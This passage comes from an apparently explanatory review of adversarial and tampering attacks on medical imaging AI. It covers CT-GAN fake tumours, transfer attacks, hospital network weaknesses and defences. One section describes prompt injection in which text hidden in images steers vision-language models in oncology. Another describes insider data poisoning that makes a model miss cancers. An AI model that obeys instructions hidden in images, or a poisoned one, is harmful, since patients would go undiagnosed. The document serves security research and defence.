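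The software picks a place in the lung, cuts out a small cube of the scan around it and blanks the cube's centre. One of two networks then fills the gap to match the surrounding tissue. One was trained on cancerous nodules (small lumps) 10 to 16 mm across, so it fills the gap with a large nodule. The other was trained on tiny harmless nodules, so it leaves nothing alarming. The software then adds noise to hide any blurring and pastes the cube back. To remove a cancer, it repeats these steps until no nodule larger than 3 mm remains. Once trained, it needs no human help and works in milliseconds.

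Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years' experience, each read 100 scans. They read the first 80 without knowing the purpose of the study. Software had added cancers to 30 of these scans and removed them from another 30. The remaining 20 were unaltered, and half of those showed cancer. On the unaltered scans, the radiologists missed cancer in one of the 30 readings where it was present and never reported it in a healthy patient. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the readings where the software had added it, and found the patient healthy in 94% of those where it had removed it.

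Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. The radiologists still accepted 60% of the added cancers as real and missed 87% of the removed ones. They also mistook some real findings for fakes. Such a warning might help radiologists catch more tampering, but it would also make them doubt genuine tumours.

The paper reports some of these results inconsistently, elsewhere giving 99.2% and 95.8% before the warning, and 70% and 90% after it. The higher figures seem to include the screening software as a fourth reader. For example, if the radiologists accepted nine of 15 added cancers (60%) and the software accepted all five, the total would be 14 of 20 (70%). The detailed table also shows fewer missed removals before the warning (81 of 90 readings, or 90%). These discrepancies don't change the overall picture, but the percentages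 from the second part are rough because it had only five scans of each kind.

The screening software had won a $1 million competition for detecting lung cancer. According to the paper's text, the attack fooled the software every time, but its table shows that the software still found cancer in four of the 30 patients whose tumours the team had tried to remove from the scans. The software reported cancer in all 30 patients whose scans had tumours added.

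The researchers also tested whether an attacker could reach the scans. With a hospital's permission, they entered its radiology department at night and took 30 seconds to hide a small device on the CT scanner's network connection. They then scanned a medical dummy and found they could intercept the images, because the hospital's network carried them in readable form.

*CT-GAN* demonstrates image tampering, so it provides no evidence about changes too small to see, though later papers sometimes cite it as if it did. For example, *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) describes the attack as "adversarial noise injected into CT scans".

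The study therefore only partly supports this view. It shows that a false image can get past specialists, so having a radiologist read every scan is not a complete safeguard. In the radiologists' opinion, about a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. But the hospital test was a break-in, so people who worry more about ordinary network security can reasonably cite it as evidence for their own view.

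In one *CT-GAN* scenario that fits the incentive argument well, a person takes out disability insurance, fakes an accident and adds a small brain haemorrhage to their own scan before making a claim. Mirsky and colleagues thought a small clinic would be a much easier target for this than a hospital. A patient who carries their scan to the next doctor on a disc might not have to attack the clinic at all.

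Faking an image has since become easier. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* reports a study in which 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half of them made with ChatGPT or RoentGen, an image generator for chest X-rays. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed the fakes without a warning. Once they knew some images were fake, they told real from fake with 75% average accuracy. According to SciTechDaily's *Even Doctors Can't Tell These AI X-Rays Are Fake*, more experienced radiologists did no better. Mickael Tordjman, who led the study, warned of lawsuits based on invented fractures. However, his team tested only wholly invented images, not altered scans of real patients, which have to match the patient's earlier scans.

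### One weakness in every copy

A weakness in a model can affect far more patients than one radiologist's mistake, because every hospital that installs a given version gets the same weights. A universal perturbation that an attacker finds for one copy should therefore work about as well on the others. In the hospital described earlier, the example device correctly flags 18 collapsed lungs a week. If 100 equally busy hospitals used it, they would together rely on it for 1,800 correct alerts a week.

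Finlayson and colleagues also expected vulnerabilities in medical software to persist for years, because hospitals find it slow and expensive to replace anything. They gave the example of the codes hospitals use to record diagnoses. In 2013, most American hospitals still used the 1978 edition, although its successor had come out in 1990.

However, even with a pattern that works at all 100 hospitals, an attacker would need access to the images in each one to disrupt them all, and the shared weights don't provide that access. The argument from scale is much stronger for fraud, where thousands of clinics could each alter their own submissions with the same purchased software. It is also stronger for a cloud service that receives images from many hospitals. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) suggests that the threat may grow as hospitals connect AI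 more closely to PACS, triage systems and cloud services.

Poisoning avoids the problem of delivery because the attacker corrupts the model before the manufacturer distributes it. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical insider who slips 250 poisoned images into a training set of a million. The resulting model misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients, and nobody finds out for years. The scenario doesn't involve adversarial images, but it shows how much damage a single change could do when many hospitals depend on one model.

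Automation makes a shared error more serious because the program can act before anyone has seen the image. With the example device, a missing alert delays the radiologist's reading, but some other devices may be used without a radiologist to correct the mistake. In April 2018 the FDA authorised a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. An adversarial image could cause such a program to miss the disease, and the patient could go home without treatment.

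### Why there are no recorded attacks

The obvious objection is that nobody seems to have done this to a real patient. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that such attacks had "yet to be found" in health care. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research institute where two of them worked, also wrote that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant real-world impact.

No confirmed clinical case seems to have become public by October 2026 either, although this is based on general news and research coverage, not a systematic search of incident records. Papers from 2026 still treat the attack as a possibility. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* describes ways someone could "theoretically" suppress an alert. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* calls the financial incentives real, but its two examples,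 a fraudulent insurance claim and a scan that evades a screening program, are hypothetical. UPMC, a Pennsylvania hospital and insurance group, told RecentlyHeard that it had not seen a significant number of AI-generated fraud attempts of any kind.

How much this silence proves depends on how likely it is that someone would notice an attack and report it. If that chance is *d* for each attack, and *n* attacks have happened independently of one another, then

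P(no reports) = (1 − *d*)ⁿ

If *d* is 1%, 100 attacks would produce no reports 37% of the time, and it would take about 300 attacks to bring that down to 5%. If *d* is 20%, 14 attacks would be enough. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence against frequent attacks that people would notice, such as sabotage that hid dozens of collapsed lungs in one hospital. It is much weaker evidence against fraud with borderline images, where the patient isn't obviously harmed and everyone who knows about the change wants to keep it secret, though it can't show that any attacks have happened.

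Finlayson and colleagues also reply that fraudsters will use the easiest method that works. As long as a false billing code or another patient's photograph is enough, nobody needs an adversarial image. The more sophisticated attack should appear only after insurers have blocked the simple ones. Similarly, email spammers learned to add innocent words to their messages once filters had begun to stop them.

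This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any lack of attacks can be explained by saying it is too early for them. A fair test would need insurers that pay according to a model's reading of an image and already check whose image it is. If they audited a large sample of submissions and found no alterations, the incentive argument would look much weaker.

Finlayson and colleagues thought that keeping vulnerable models out of hospitals in the meantime might do more harm than good, and warned that rules written too early could be based on the wrong threats. They suggested starting with a modest precaution. A scanner or camera would store a hash, a short code computed from the image file, when it captured an image, and investigators could later compare it with the hash of the file the model received. Insurers and hospitals could also use the stored hashes to search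 for unnoticed past attacks. The check would miss a patch on the camera lens, because the pattern would already be in the picture when the hash was computed.

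## The view that ordinary break-ins are the greater danger

To add an adversarial pattern to the chest X-ray of the man in the emergency department, an outsider must first break into the X-ray machine, the PACS, the example device's server or the network that joins them. Sceptics point out that anyone who has got that far can usually do more harm with less work by ordinary means. They want hospitals to spend their security money on logins, software updates and network barriers, which also keep out most outsiders trying to plant an adversarial image.

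### What an intruder gains from an adversarial image

If the intruder can write to the PACS, they can delete the man's X-ray, so that nobody reads it until someone notices it is missing. They can store a healthy person's X-ray under his name, which would mislead the radiologist as well as the device. They can also copy the images and threaten to publish them, or encrypt the server and demand a ransom. The same access often permits several of these attacks. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is That Really My X-Ray?* that the DICOM standard doesn't require a server to give different users different rights. A server that accepts connections from strangers will typically carry out any command they send, whether to search, retrieve, forward or store.

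An attacker using adversarial images needs the same access as in an ordinary break-in. They must also train a substitute model, hope that the attack transfers to a device they have probably never queried, and alter the X-ray in the short time before the device reads it. Even if the attack succeeds, the radiologist still sees the collapsed lung, but later.

A small formula makes the choice explicit. Let *A* be the cost of breaking in. An adversarial image costs a further *G*, succeeds with probability *q* and is then worth *V* to the attacker. An ordinary attack from the same position costs a further *S*, nearly always succeeds and is worth *W*. The attacker should prefer the adversarial image only if

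*qV* − *G* − *A* > *W* − *S* − *A*

Both attacks require breaking in, so that effort cancels out. Since *G* is larger than *S* and *q* is below 1, an attacker has reason to use the adversarial image only if it is worth more than the ordinary attack.

Secrecy is the most obvious advantage an adversarial image could give an intruder. Staff will notice a deleted X-ray and can take another, whereas an adversarial image looks normal. But ordinary image tampering can look normal too, and an intruder who paints out the edge of a collapsed lung fools the radiologist as well as the device. The advantage is therefore limited to a fairly narrow case, in which the intruder wants secrecy, no person checks the device's answer, and someone may later compare the image with the patient. A program that screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician might be an example. An audit could expose a swapped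 retinal photograph, because the blood vessels would not match the patient's, but it might well miss a change of one grey level.

### Research rules and real attackers

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made the general version of this criticism in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found well over fifty papers that proposed defences against small changes to an image and used much the same rules. The attacker receives a random image that the model handles correctly, may alter it only within a small limit, and wins if the model then makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to obey those rules but could not find a compelling one, since attackers often benefit from being subtle but seldom depend on it.

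The best-known example of this argument involves a stop sign. Researchers had shown that stickers on a sign could make a self-driving car's model misread it, but this takes skill and may fail on a different model. Anyone can knock the sign over, which works in any light and against every model. Similarly, an attacker in a hospital could delete a patient's X-ray instead of altering it to mislead a model.

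Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to make a mistake. Each week, the example device misses two of 20 collapsed lungs without any interference from an attacker. Many of the defences they reviewed made models less accurate on ordinary images. If such a defence raised the misses from two to three, one more patient a week would wait longer, to protect against an attack that nobody has yet reported in a hospital.

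Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper who had introduced FGSM four years earlier, disagreed with his colleagues on this point. In a passage under his own name, he argues that security depends less on the number of errors than on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. That seems right for an attacker with a particular target, who can't choose which collapsed lungs the device will miss on its own but can use FGSM to target a chosen scan.

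The paper is also less reassuring about adversarial images than sceptics sometimes suggest. Gilmer and colleagues mainly criticise the rule that a change must be tiny. They define an adversarial example as any input designed to make a model fail, and they take seriously an attacker who can submit anything that doesn't look suspicious. The dishonest dermatologist described by Finlayson and colleagues is roughly in that position. The insurer's reviewer never sees the original photograph, so the altered one only has to look like an ordinary picture of a mole, and the dermatologist can change it more than the research rules allow.

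In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), including researchers from Meta and Norton, asked what attackers of working systems do in practice. They report in their conference slides that they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, websites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the team found tricks that had been around for decades.

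The sample contained only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it may have missed successful gradient attacks. Such attacks can leave a model confidently wrong, as they did with the three medical models that Finlayson and colleagues attacked. On their poster, Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, but write that "we cannot prove it (yet)".

Their evidence on the work and money an attack takes is more persuasive. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The winners were the last to submit, while the third-placed team was the first, so the number of queries is a poor measure of the work an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks against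 machine learning from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's labour.

None of these case studies comes from medicine, and the differences matter. Facebook's spam detector, another of the examples, has four layers, and the first ones block bulk attacks before deep learning is needed. In the example hospital, the forwarding rule sends every new chest X-ray in the PACS straight to the model. But outsiders can't easily test the example device the way they can test a spam filter, by sending a message and seeing whether it gets through.

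Later work on other systems also supports this view. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper about software that detects network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese's finding that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade such a detector. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* concludes that attacks on commercial cloud services work less well than research papers claim, and attributes the gap to common mistakes in the experiments.

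### How hospitals can protect images, and how often they do

The sceptics' case depends on break-ins being easy enough to worry about. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) lists DICOM's security features: encrypted connections, encrypted files, digital signatures, audit messages and several ways to log in. All of these are optional for both manufacturers and hospitals.

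Two of these features help protect against altered images. Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the connection between two machines so that an intruder on the network cannot read the X-ray or change it unnoticed, but it does not protect the X-ray once it is stored in the PACS. A digital signature, which the X-ray machine computes from the image with a secret key, stays with the file. If anyone later changes the image, even one pixel by one grey level, the signature no longer matches. An intruder could remove the signature, however, so this protection works only if the receiving software rejects unsigned images.

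Many systems rely on a much weaker protection, the AE title, which is the name each DICOM program has. A server may refuse callers that don't use the right title, but Yaben and colleagues point out that these names are sent unencrypted and are easy to fake.

In October 2025, Brüggemann and colleagues scanned the internet for medical systems and found 9,141 responding DICOM services. Only 4.6% supported TLS. The team requested one patient record from each service that accepted a connection, checking only whether the request succeeded, and found that 1,780 allowed access to patient data without a login. They also found 917 services using HL7, a format that hospitals use to send patient details and results between systems. HL7 messages often include the radiologist's written report. None of these services showed signs of using HL7's login feature, and only 14 seemed to check who was sending.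 The team didn't try to change any data, but thought that an outsider could do so on almost all of these services.

Yaben and colleagues scanned in January 2026 and made more effort to remove decoys, which security researchers set up to attract and study attackers. Of 6,646 addresses that appeared to offer DICOM, they discarded 2,625 as decoys or faulty responses. Another 42 refused the connection. The remaining 3,979 accepted connections without encryption or a login, and 1,551 of those ran software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely.

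The 3,979 figure is more than double Brüggemann's 1,780 mainly because the tests were different. For ethical reasons, Yaben and colleagues only connected to each server and sent a test message to check whether the service was working. A server that responds may still block access to records, so the lower figure is better evidence of open patient data. Older counts, such as the 1,849 DICOM servers that Mirsky and colleagues found with a quick search in 2019, also used different methods, so the differences between counts are not reliable evidence of a trend.

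Exposed servers also do not represent hospitals in general. Yaben and colleagues could link only five of the addresses to hospitals, along with several clinics, although their method of identifying owners was incomplete. Their laboratory tests are more relevant to a well-run hospital, which keeps its PACS off the public internet. They installed four PACS servers and two image viewers. None of the six required a login for DICOM connections, and none encrypted images in storage or in transit. An intruder who reaches the internal network by some other route, as Mirsky's team did in their night-time test, may therefore face few barriers. Neither survey examined the images, so there is no comparable figure for digital signatures.

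When Yaben and colleagues told those responsible, few fixed the problem. Fewer than 5% of the services became noticeably safer between the April and May scans, and those improvements may have been coincidental. Most manufacturers were resistant or sceptical, and some blamed their customers' settings.

Both teams also ran decoys. Brüggemann and colleagues logged 3,425 DICOM requests in nine months, 87% of which only checked whether the server was there. Yaben and colleagues ran two decoys for 324 days and recorded 15 requests for patient records in bulk. Twelve of the 15 came from an academic institution that says on its website that its network scans are harmless. Nobody went on to download an image. Experienced attackers may have recognised the decoys and left, but these results provide little evidence that outsiders are looking for medical images and none that they are trying to alter them.

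### The 2026 recalls

Attackers can also get in through flaws in current imaging products. On 30 January 2026, GE HealthCare wrote to customers about its Centricity Universal Viewer, software that displays mammograms and other medical images. According to *Class 2 Device Recall Centricity Universal Viewer 6.0* (FDA, 2026), an entry in the agency's recall database, the software could expose users' login details on the workstation. Someone who obtained them could affect the system's availability or manipulate data. This entry, Z-1571-2026, covers 40 units of version 5.0. Iversen (2026), in *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall*, describes a companion entry, Z-1569-2026, which covers 1,568 units of version 7.0.

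Hospitals could keep using the recalled viewer while they waited for a correction, provided they secured workstations and, where possible, managed logins centrally. A Class 2 recall means that a fault may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that serious harm is unlikely. The HIPAA Journal's *FDA Issues Recall Notice for GE HealthCare Centricity Universal Viewer* reports that the company found the flaw in routine testing and had no reports of unauthorised access to patient data. An attacker would need to be physically at the workstation, which rules out most online criminals but not staff or visitors.

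The flaw in Intelerad's IntelePACS sounds worse. Yesil (2026) writes in *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* that an attacker could take over an administrator's session, modify or delete patients' studies and lock out legitimate users. He reports that the FDA also put this recall in Class 2. His article is short and second-hand, and it gives no recall number, affected versions or number of units, so these details need checking against the FDA's own entry. Intelerad told hospitals to restrict access while it worked on a fix.

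Smaller recalls have followed the same pattern. *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability* (Iversen, 2026) reports a Class 2 recall over a weakness in how a server connected to the scanners checked users' identities.

These recalls support the claim that an intruder can reach images without knowing anything about machine learning. An intruder with administrator rights in IntelePACS would have the choice described above, between deleting the man's X-ray and painstakingly perturbing it. But recalls record weaknesses, so sceptics can't count them as attacks, just as their opponents can't count laboratory demonstrations.

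### Attacks that disrupted care

Sceptics can point to actual ransomware attacks. In May 2017, WannaCry spread between Windows computers that lacked a security update, and British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. It also infected some scanners, although WannaCry's makers don't seem to have been targeting hospitals. Yaben and colleagues cite the 2024 attacks on Ascension, an American hospital group, and Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments. Hospitals had to cancel procedures, divert ambulances and go back to paper records. They also cite a European Commission count of 309 cybersecurity incidents in the health sector in 2023.

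Most of the machines at risk in such an attack are ordinary computers. Phil Englert, director of medical device security at Health-ISAC, a group through which health care companies share information on threats, says medical devices make up 5% to 11% of the equipment on a hospital's network. In FedTech's *FDA Tightens Its Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), he says that ransomware has harmed patients' safety by cutting off access to devices and their data. The example device would stop sending alerts even if ransomware locked only the PACS, because it would receive no X-rays.

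Figures on attacks that affected devices themselves come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. TechTarget's *Medical device security improves, but cyberattacks remain pervasive* reports a survey by RunSafe, which makes security software for devices. In March 2026, RunSafe questioned 551 people involved in buying medical devices, and nearly a quarter said a cybersecurity incident had affected their devices. Of those who had experienced an attack, 80% reported a moderate or significant effect on patient care, which could mean anything from manual workarounds to longer hospital stays.

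That 80% is probably based on answers from about 130 people, none of whom had to document what happened. Some of the other figures are inconsistent. Nearly 30% said they used devices that the manufacturer no longer supported, yet 44% reportedly used unsupported devices with known, unpatched flaws. The second group should be part of the first, so the 44% may be a share of a smaller group. The survey is reasonable evidence that such incidents are common, but a poor measure of their frequency.

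No adversarial image is known to have been used in a clinical setting, so even the lower end of this evidence seems enough to show that ordinary break-ins are the greater danger among attacks that interrupt care. The evidence is much less conclusive about fraud, because the people involved have every reason to hide it.

### Attackers who don't need to break in

The argument about access applies to criminals who want money from the hospital, vandals, and most outsiders who want to hurt a particular patient. It applies only in part to hospital employees. A radiographer or IT administrator may already have access to the PACS and so have no need to break in, but they can still delete or swap an image more easily than they can perturb it. Secrecy matters more to them, however, because if the PACS keeps a log, a deletion appears under their name, while a subtle change made on the X-ray machine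 before the file is sent may leave no such trace.

The argument fails for the dermatologist, the drug company and the patient with a disability claim, who all submit images lawfully. They want a particular answer from a model or a doctor, and deleting the image or encrypting a server would not get it for them, so *W* in the formula is zero or less for every attack that merely causes disruption. Their realistic alternatives are other frauds, such as a false billing code, a photograph of someone else's mole or a convincingly painted tumour. Apruzzese's point about cost still applies to that choice. Finlayson and colleagues accept it, but disagree with the sceptics about what happens once insurers have made the cheap frauds difficult.

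Better protection for the PACS won't settle that question, because this kind of attacker alters the image before it enters anyone else's system. TLS would deliver the dermatologist's photograph to the insurer with the adversarial pattern intact. A digital signature would help only if the camera applied it at capture, with a key the dermatologist couldn't access. If the clinic's own computer signs the file after the alteration, the altered file will pass the insurer's check.

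## How attacks and defences perform under clinical conditions

A dishonest dermatologist can submit an altered photograph without breaking into any system, but the photograph still has to fool a model that the dermatologist has probably never seen. An intruder who alters an X-ray in the PACS has the same problem. Finlayson and colleagues reduced the accuracy of all three models they attacked to 0%, but they had full knowledge of those models. The practical danger of adversarial images depends on how much of that effect remains when the attacker has to guess how the model works.

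### Attacks without the model or its data

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) tested how well attacks work as the attacker knows less about the target. They used photographs of the retina, chest X-rays, and microscope images of lymph nodes that might contain breast cancer. For each image type, they split the training data into two halves with no patients in common. They trained the target on one half and the attacker's substitute network on either the same half or the other. Each network was an Inception-v3 or a DenseNet-121. The attacker could not query the target but could use FGSM or PGD to change each pixel by about 2.5 grey levels.

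The table gives the target's average AUC, for which guessing would give 0.50. All these networks started training from random weights.

| Attacker's substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, other images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different design, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
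| Different design, other images | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different design, half as many other images | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

On chest X-rays, the best-informed attacker lowered the AUC by 0.27 and the worst-informed lowered it by 0.06, about a fifth as much. The proportion was about a seventh for retinal images and about a third for lymph node images. When the researchers randomly shuffled the same changes around the chest X-rays, the AUC stayed at 0.75, so the 0.06 loss came from the attack and not from noise in general.

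These figures are for networks trained from random weights. Many manufacturers instead start from a network pre-trained on everyday photographs, which helps the attacker a great deal if the substitute starts the same way. When both target and substitute were pre-trained and then trained on the same medical images, the retinal AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.00 if they had the same design and to 0.24 if they had different ones. On chest X-rays it fell from 0.78 to 0.31 and 0.50 respectively. Attacks on a pre-trained retinal model were much weaker when the substitute was trained from random weights, reducing the AUC only to 0.80 even with the same design. Bortsova and colleagues think that pre-trained networks keep some of what they learned from photographs and so make similar mistakes. On lymph node images, pre-training did not improve accuracy and made these attacks transfer less well.

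The most realistic combination of conditions is probably a pre-trained target, a substitute model of a different design and separate medical images. The team tested it only on targets with small training sets, about 4,000 images for the retina and for chest X-rays. The retinal AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.45, and the chest X-ray AUC from 0.69 to 0.62. An outsider might therefore do little to the example device but could badly damage a retinal screening program, which may also work without a clinician reading the image.

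These results may overstate how well the attacks would work in practice, because the two halves of each collection came from the same source, whereas a manufacturer's private images might come from different hospitals and machines. They may also understate it, because the averages cover all test images, while a fraudster can pick borderline ones, and because FGSM and PGD are not the best methods for transfer.

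The researchers could already faintly see changes of this size when they compared chest X-rays side by side, though they didn't test whether radiologists could. They took this visibility as a reason to doubt Ma and colleagues' claim that medical models are easy to attack. An attacker without access to the model had to make visible changes before the attack became very effective.

They advise manufacturers to keep network designs and training data confidential, and to consider less standard components where this doesn't reduce accuracy much. They would still have manufacturers publish how they evaluated the product. This advice is for devices whose users have a motive to manipulate the result and could alter the input unnoticed. It fits the insurer's melanoma model much better than it fits the example device.

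### A larger transfer study with weaker evidence

Curl and colleagues ran a far larger experiment in 2026, with 3,500 combinations of images, models and attacks. The images came from the public collections PathMNIST (tissue samples), DermaMNIST (skin lesions), RetinaMNIST (retinas) and CheXpert (chest X-rays). Four of the seven models were convolutional networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3). The other three (ViT-B/16, DeiT and Swin) were vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares and compute how the squares relate to one another. The seven attacks were FGSM, PGD, four other variants of FGSM, and an ensemble attack that combines the gradients of several models. The limit on how much an attack could change each pixel ranged from two to 32 grey levels.

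Curl and colleagues measured each attack's success rate and how much it altered the image, using structural similarity, signal-to-noise ratio, and the overall distance between the original and altered images. These three measures were strongly correlated with one another (absolute correlations of at least 0.87), but none had a correlation above 0.11 with success. They therefore argue that researchers should report these measures alongside the success rate. Attacks transferred between transformers 91.1% to 93.4% of the time. Among convolutional networks, the rate ranged from 72.0% to 82.4%, with ResNet-50 the hardest target and Inception-v3 the easiest.

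These success rates are hard to trust because the models lacked medical training, and the chest X-ray results add to the doubt. On those images, attacks transferred between convolutional networks 52.8% of the time and between transformers 100%. A transformer that misread every X-ray before the attack would also produce a figure of 100%. Curl and colleagues don't report the error rate on unaltered images, which would show whether this happened.

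The ensemble attack had a 92.3% success rate on models other than the nominal substitute, compared with about 81% for the other methods. But it used the gradients of every model in the same family, which seems to include the target itself, and that would make it close to a white-box attack.

The study also did not test transfer between a convolutional network and a transformer. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski describe work by Mahmood and colleagues, who found transformers as vulnerable as convolutional networks to white-box attacks but thought that differences in transfer could help defend against black-box attacks. Bortsova's smaller experiment is still better evidence of what an attacker who doesn't know the target can do.

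### Resizing, compression and different scanners

Both teams altered images that they had already resized for the model. An intruder in the hospital has to alter the full-size file in the PACS, which the device then shrinks. Suppose the device reduces an X-ray from 2,048 × 2,048 pixels to 512 × 512 by averaging each block of 16 pixels. An attacker who knows this can shift all 16 pixels in a block by two grey levels in the same direction, and the average also shifts by two levels. If the attacker guesses the resizing method wrong and the directions within a block are unrelated, the changes mostly cancel, and the average typically shifts by 2/√16, or half a grey level, in a direction largely unrelated to the model's weights.

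Resizing is a serious obstacle only while the attacker doesn't know how the device does it. The averaging involved is simple arithmetic, so an attacker who knows the method can include it when calculating the gradient. The same applies to the brightness adjustment that many programs make before analysing an X-ray.

Lossy compression, such as JPEG, is harder for an attacker to handle because it rounds off fine detail and may erase a change of one or two grey levels. Rounding also has no useful gradient. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a way round this. The attacker runs the real compression to see what the model will receive, but calculates the gradient as if compression had changed nothing. The approximation is good when the compressed image stays close to the original, as a diagnostic image must. The attacker doesn't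 face this problem in a hospital that stores its images without loss.

Differences between scanners matter less to an attacker who alters the file after the scan, because the pattern never has to pass through a scanner. They matter more if the substitute model was trained on images from another manufacturer's scanners, or if the attacker wants one universal pattern for many hospitals. An attacker who doesn't know the exact processing can average the gradient over many plausible versions of it, as Brown and colleagues did for their patch, but a pattern that has to work with all of them will usually be weaker with each one. Neither Bortsova's team nor Curl's measured these losses, so we can't tell from their results how much harder a real hospital's processing would make an attack.

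### What radiologists notice

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested a breast cancer model and radiologists on the same kind of altered mammogram. Their software inserted cancerous tissue into normal images and removed it from images that showed cancer. This is image tampering, like the fake CT scans in *CT-GAN*, although Zhou and colleagues call the results adversarial images.

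Their model had an AUC of 0.82 and correctly classified 363 of 438 test images. Altering those 363 images made the model misclassify 251 of them (69.1%), including 42 of the 44 images where a cancer was removed and 209 of the 319 where one was added. A model that responds to visible tissue should change its answer when the tissue changes, so the misclassification rate reflects the quality of the forgeries more than any weakness in the model.

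Five breast-imaging readers, with between less than one year and 14 years of experience, then judged whether images were real. They found between 29% and 71% of the fakes. In a session that contained only real mammograms, though the readers didn't know this, two recognised 89% and 92% as real. The others did much worse, with the lowest recognising about half.

The team then showed the readers 100 real mammograms beside their altered versions. Afterwards, the two most experienced readers were significantly worse at recognising real images, and the other three showed no significant change. Mirsky's radiologists also began to doubt genuine findings after a warning.

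Half the images in the main sessions were fake, whereas in a hospital nearly all would be real. Suppose one mammogram in 10,000 is fake, and a reader catches 71% of fakes but also flags 5% of real images. That reader would wrongly flag about 700 real images for every fake caught. No clinic could investigate them all, so visual inspection by radiologists is a poor way to find rare fakes.

Adversarial images in the strict sense leave the disease visible, so Zhou and colleagues expected experts to catch such attacks easily, since the model's answer would contradict the image. This is plausible when the radiologist sees both the image and the answer, but they didn't test it. Their readers judged only whether images were real, as did the radiologists in the later study of wholly invented X-rays. Neither team asked readers to diagnose a patient while seeing the wrong answer from an attacked model,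 which is the situation that matters most.

With the example device, the radiologist may not notice an attack. A collapsed lung that raised no alert would look like an ordinary miss, because the device already misses about two of the 20 each week.

### Words hidden in images

Written instructions avoid most of the transfer problem, because the same English sentence can work on any vision-language model that reads English. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), Clusmann and colleagues tried 594 attacks on four general-purpose models: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. All four were susceptible, and some attacks used text in the image that a person would be unlikely to notice.

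All four models date from 2024 and have since been surpassed, so the study can't show how often a current model would follow instructions written in an image. Clinical software could also disrupt the attack by shrinking the image, which may make very small lettering unreadable. A hospital could blank out any text near the edges before sending an image to the model, but this would miss faint words placed over the lungs.

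### Testing a defence against someone who knows about it

A defence can look excellent if researchers test it only with attacks that were not designed to get around it. For instance, they might create adversarial images against an ordinary model and then show that a new filter stops them. The defence usually performs worse against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of it.

Tramèr and colleagues built adaptive attacks on thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the inventors had already tried adaptive attacks themselves, but the team weakened all thirteen defences with known methods. They attacked the whole system, including any filters in front of the model. Where a defence relied on randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They also looked for cases where the inventors had aimed their attack at the wrong goal, such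 as fooling several detectors when only one mattered.

One defence deliberately made gradients useless by making the network's output jump after tiny changes to the image. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 50.0% under attack. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random changes to each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, lower than adversarial training would have achieved alone.

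A defence that relies on randomness can fail even when the attacker doesn't alter the image. One of the thirteen defences misclassified an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time because of its random draws, so an attacker could keep submitting the same image until the defence got it wrong. An insurer that let clinics resubmit rejected photographs would have to consider this risk.

One defence remained partly effective, with its accuracy falling from 55% to 37%, and Tramèr and colleagues stress that the ideas behind some of the others may still have merit. They also found that no single attack worked against all thirteen, so passing a standard set of attacks is weak evidence that a new defence works.

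An adaptive attack usually assumes full access to the model, which few real attackers would have. Bortsova and colleagues therefore distinguish adaptive white-box attacks, which show the worst that could happen, from transfer attacks, which show what a typical outsider might achieve. A defence that fails the white-box test may still stop an outsider, but its manufacturer shouldn't claim that it works against all attackers.

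### Training on adversarial images

Adversarial training is the best-known defence and one of the few to have held up at all. The developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*

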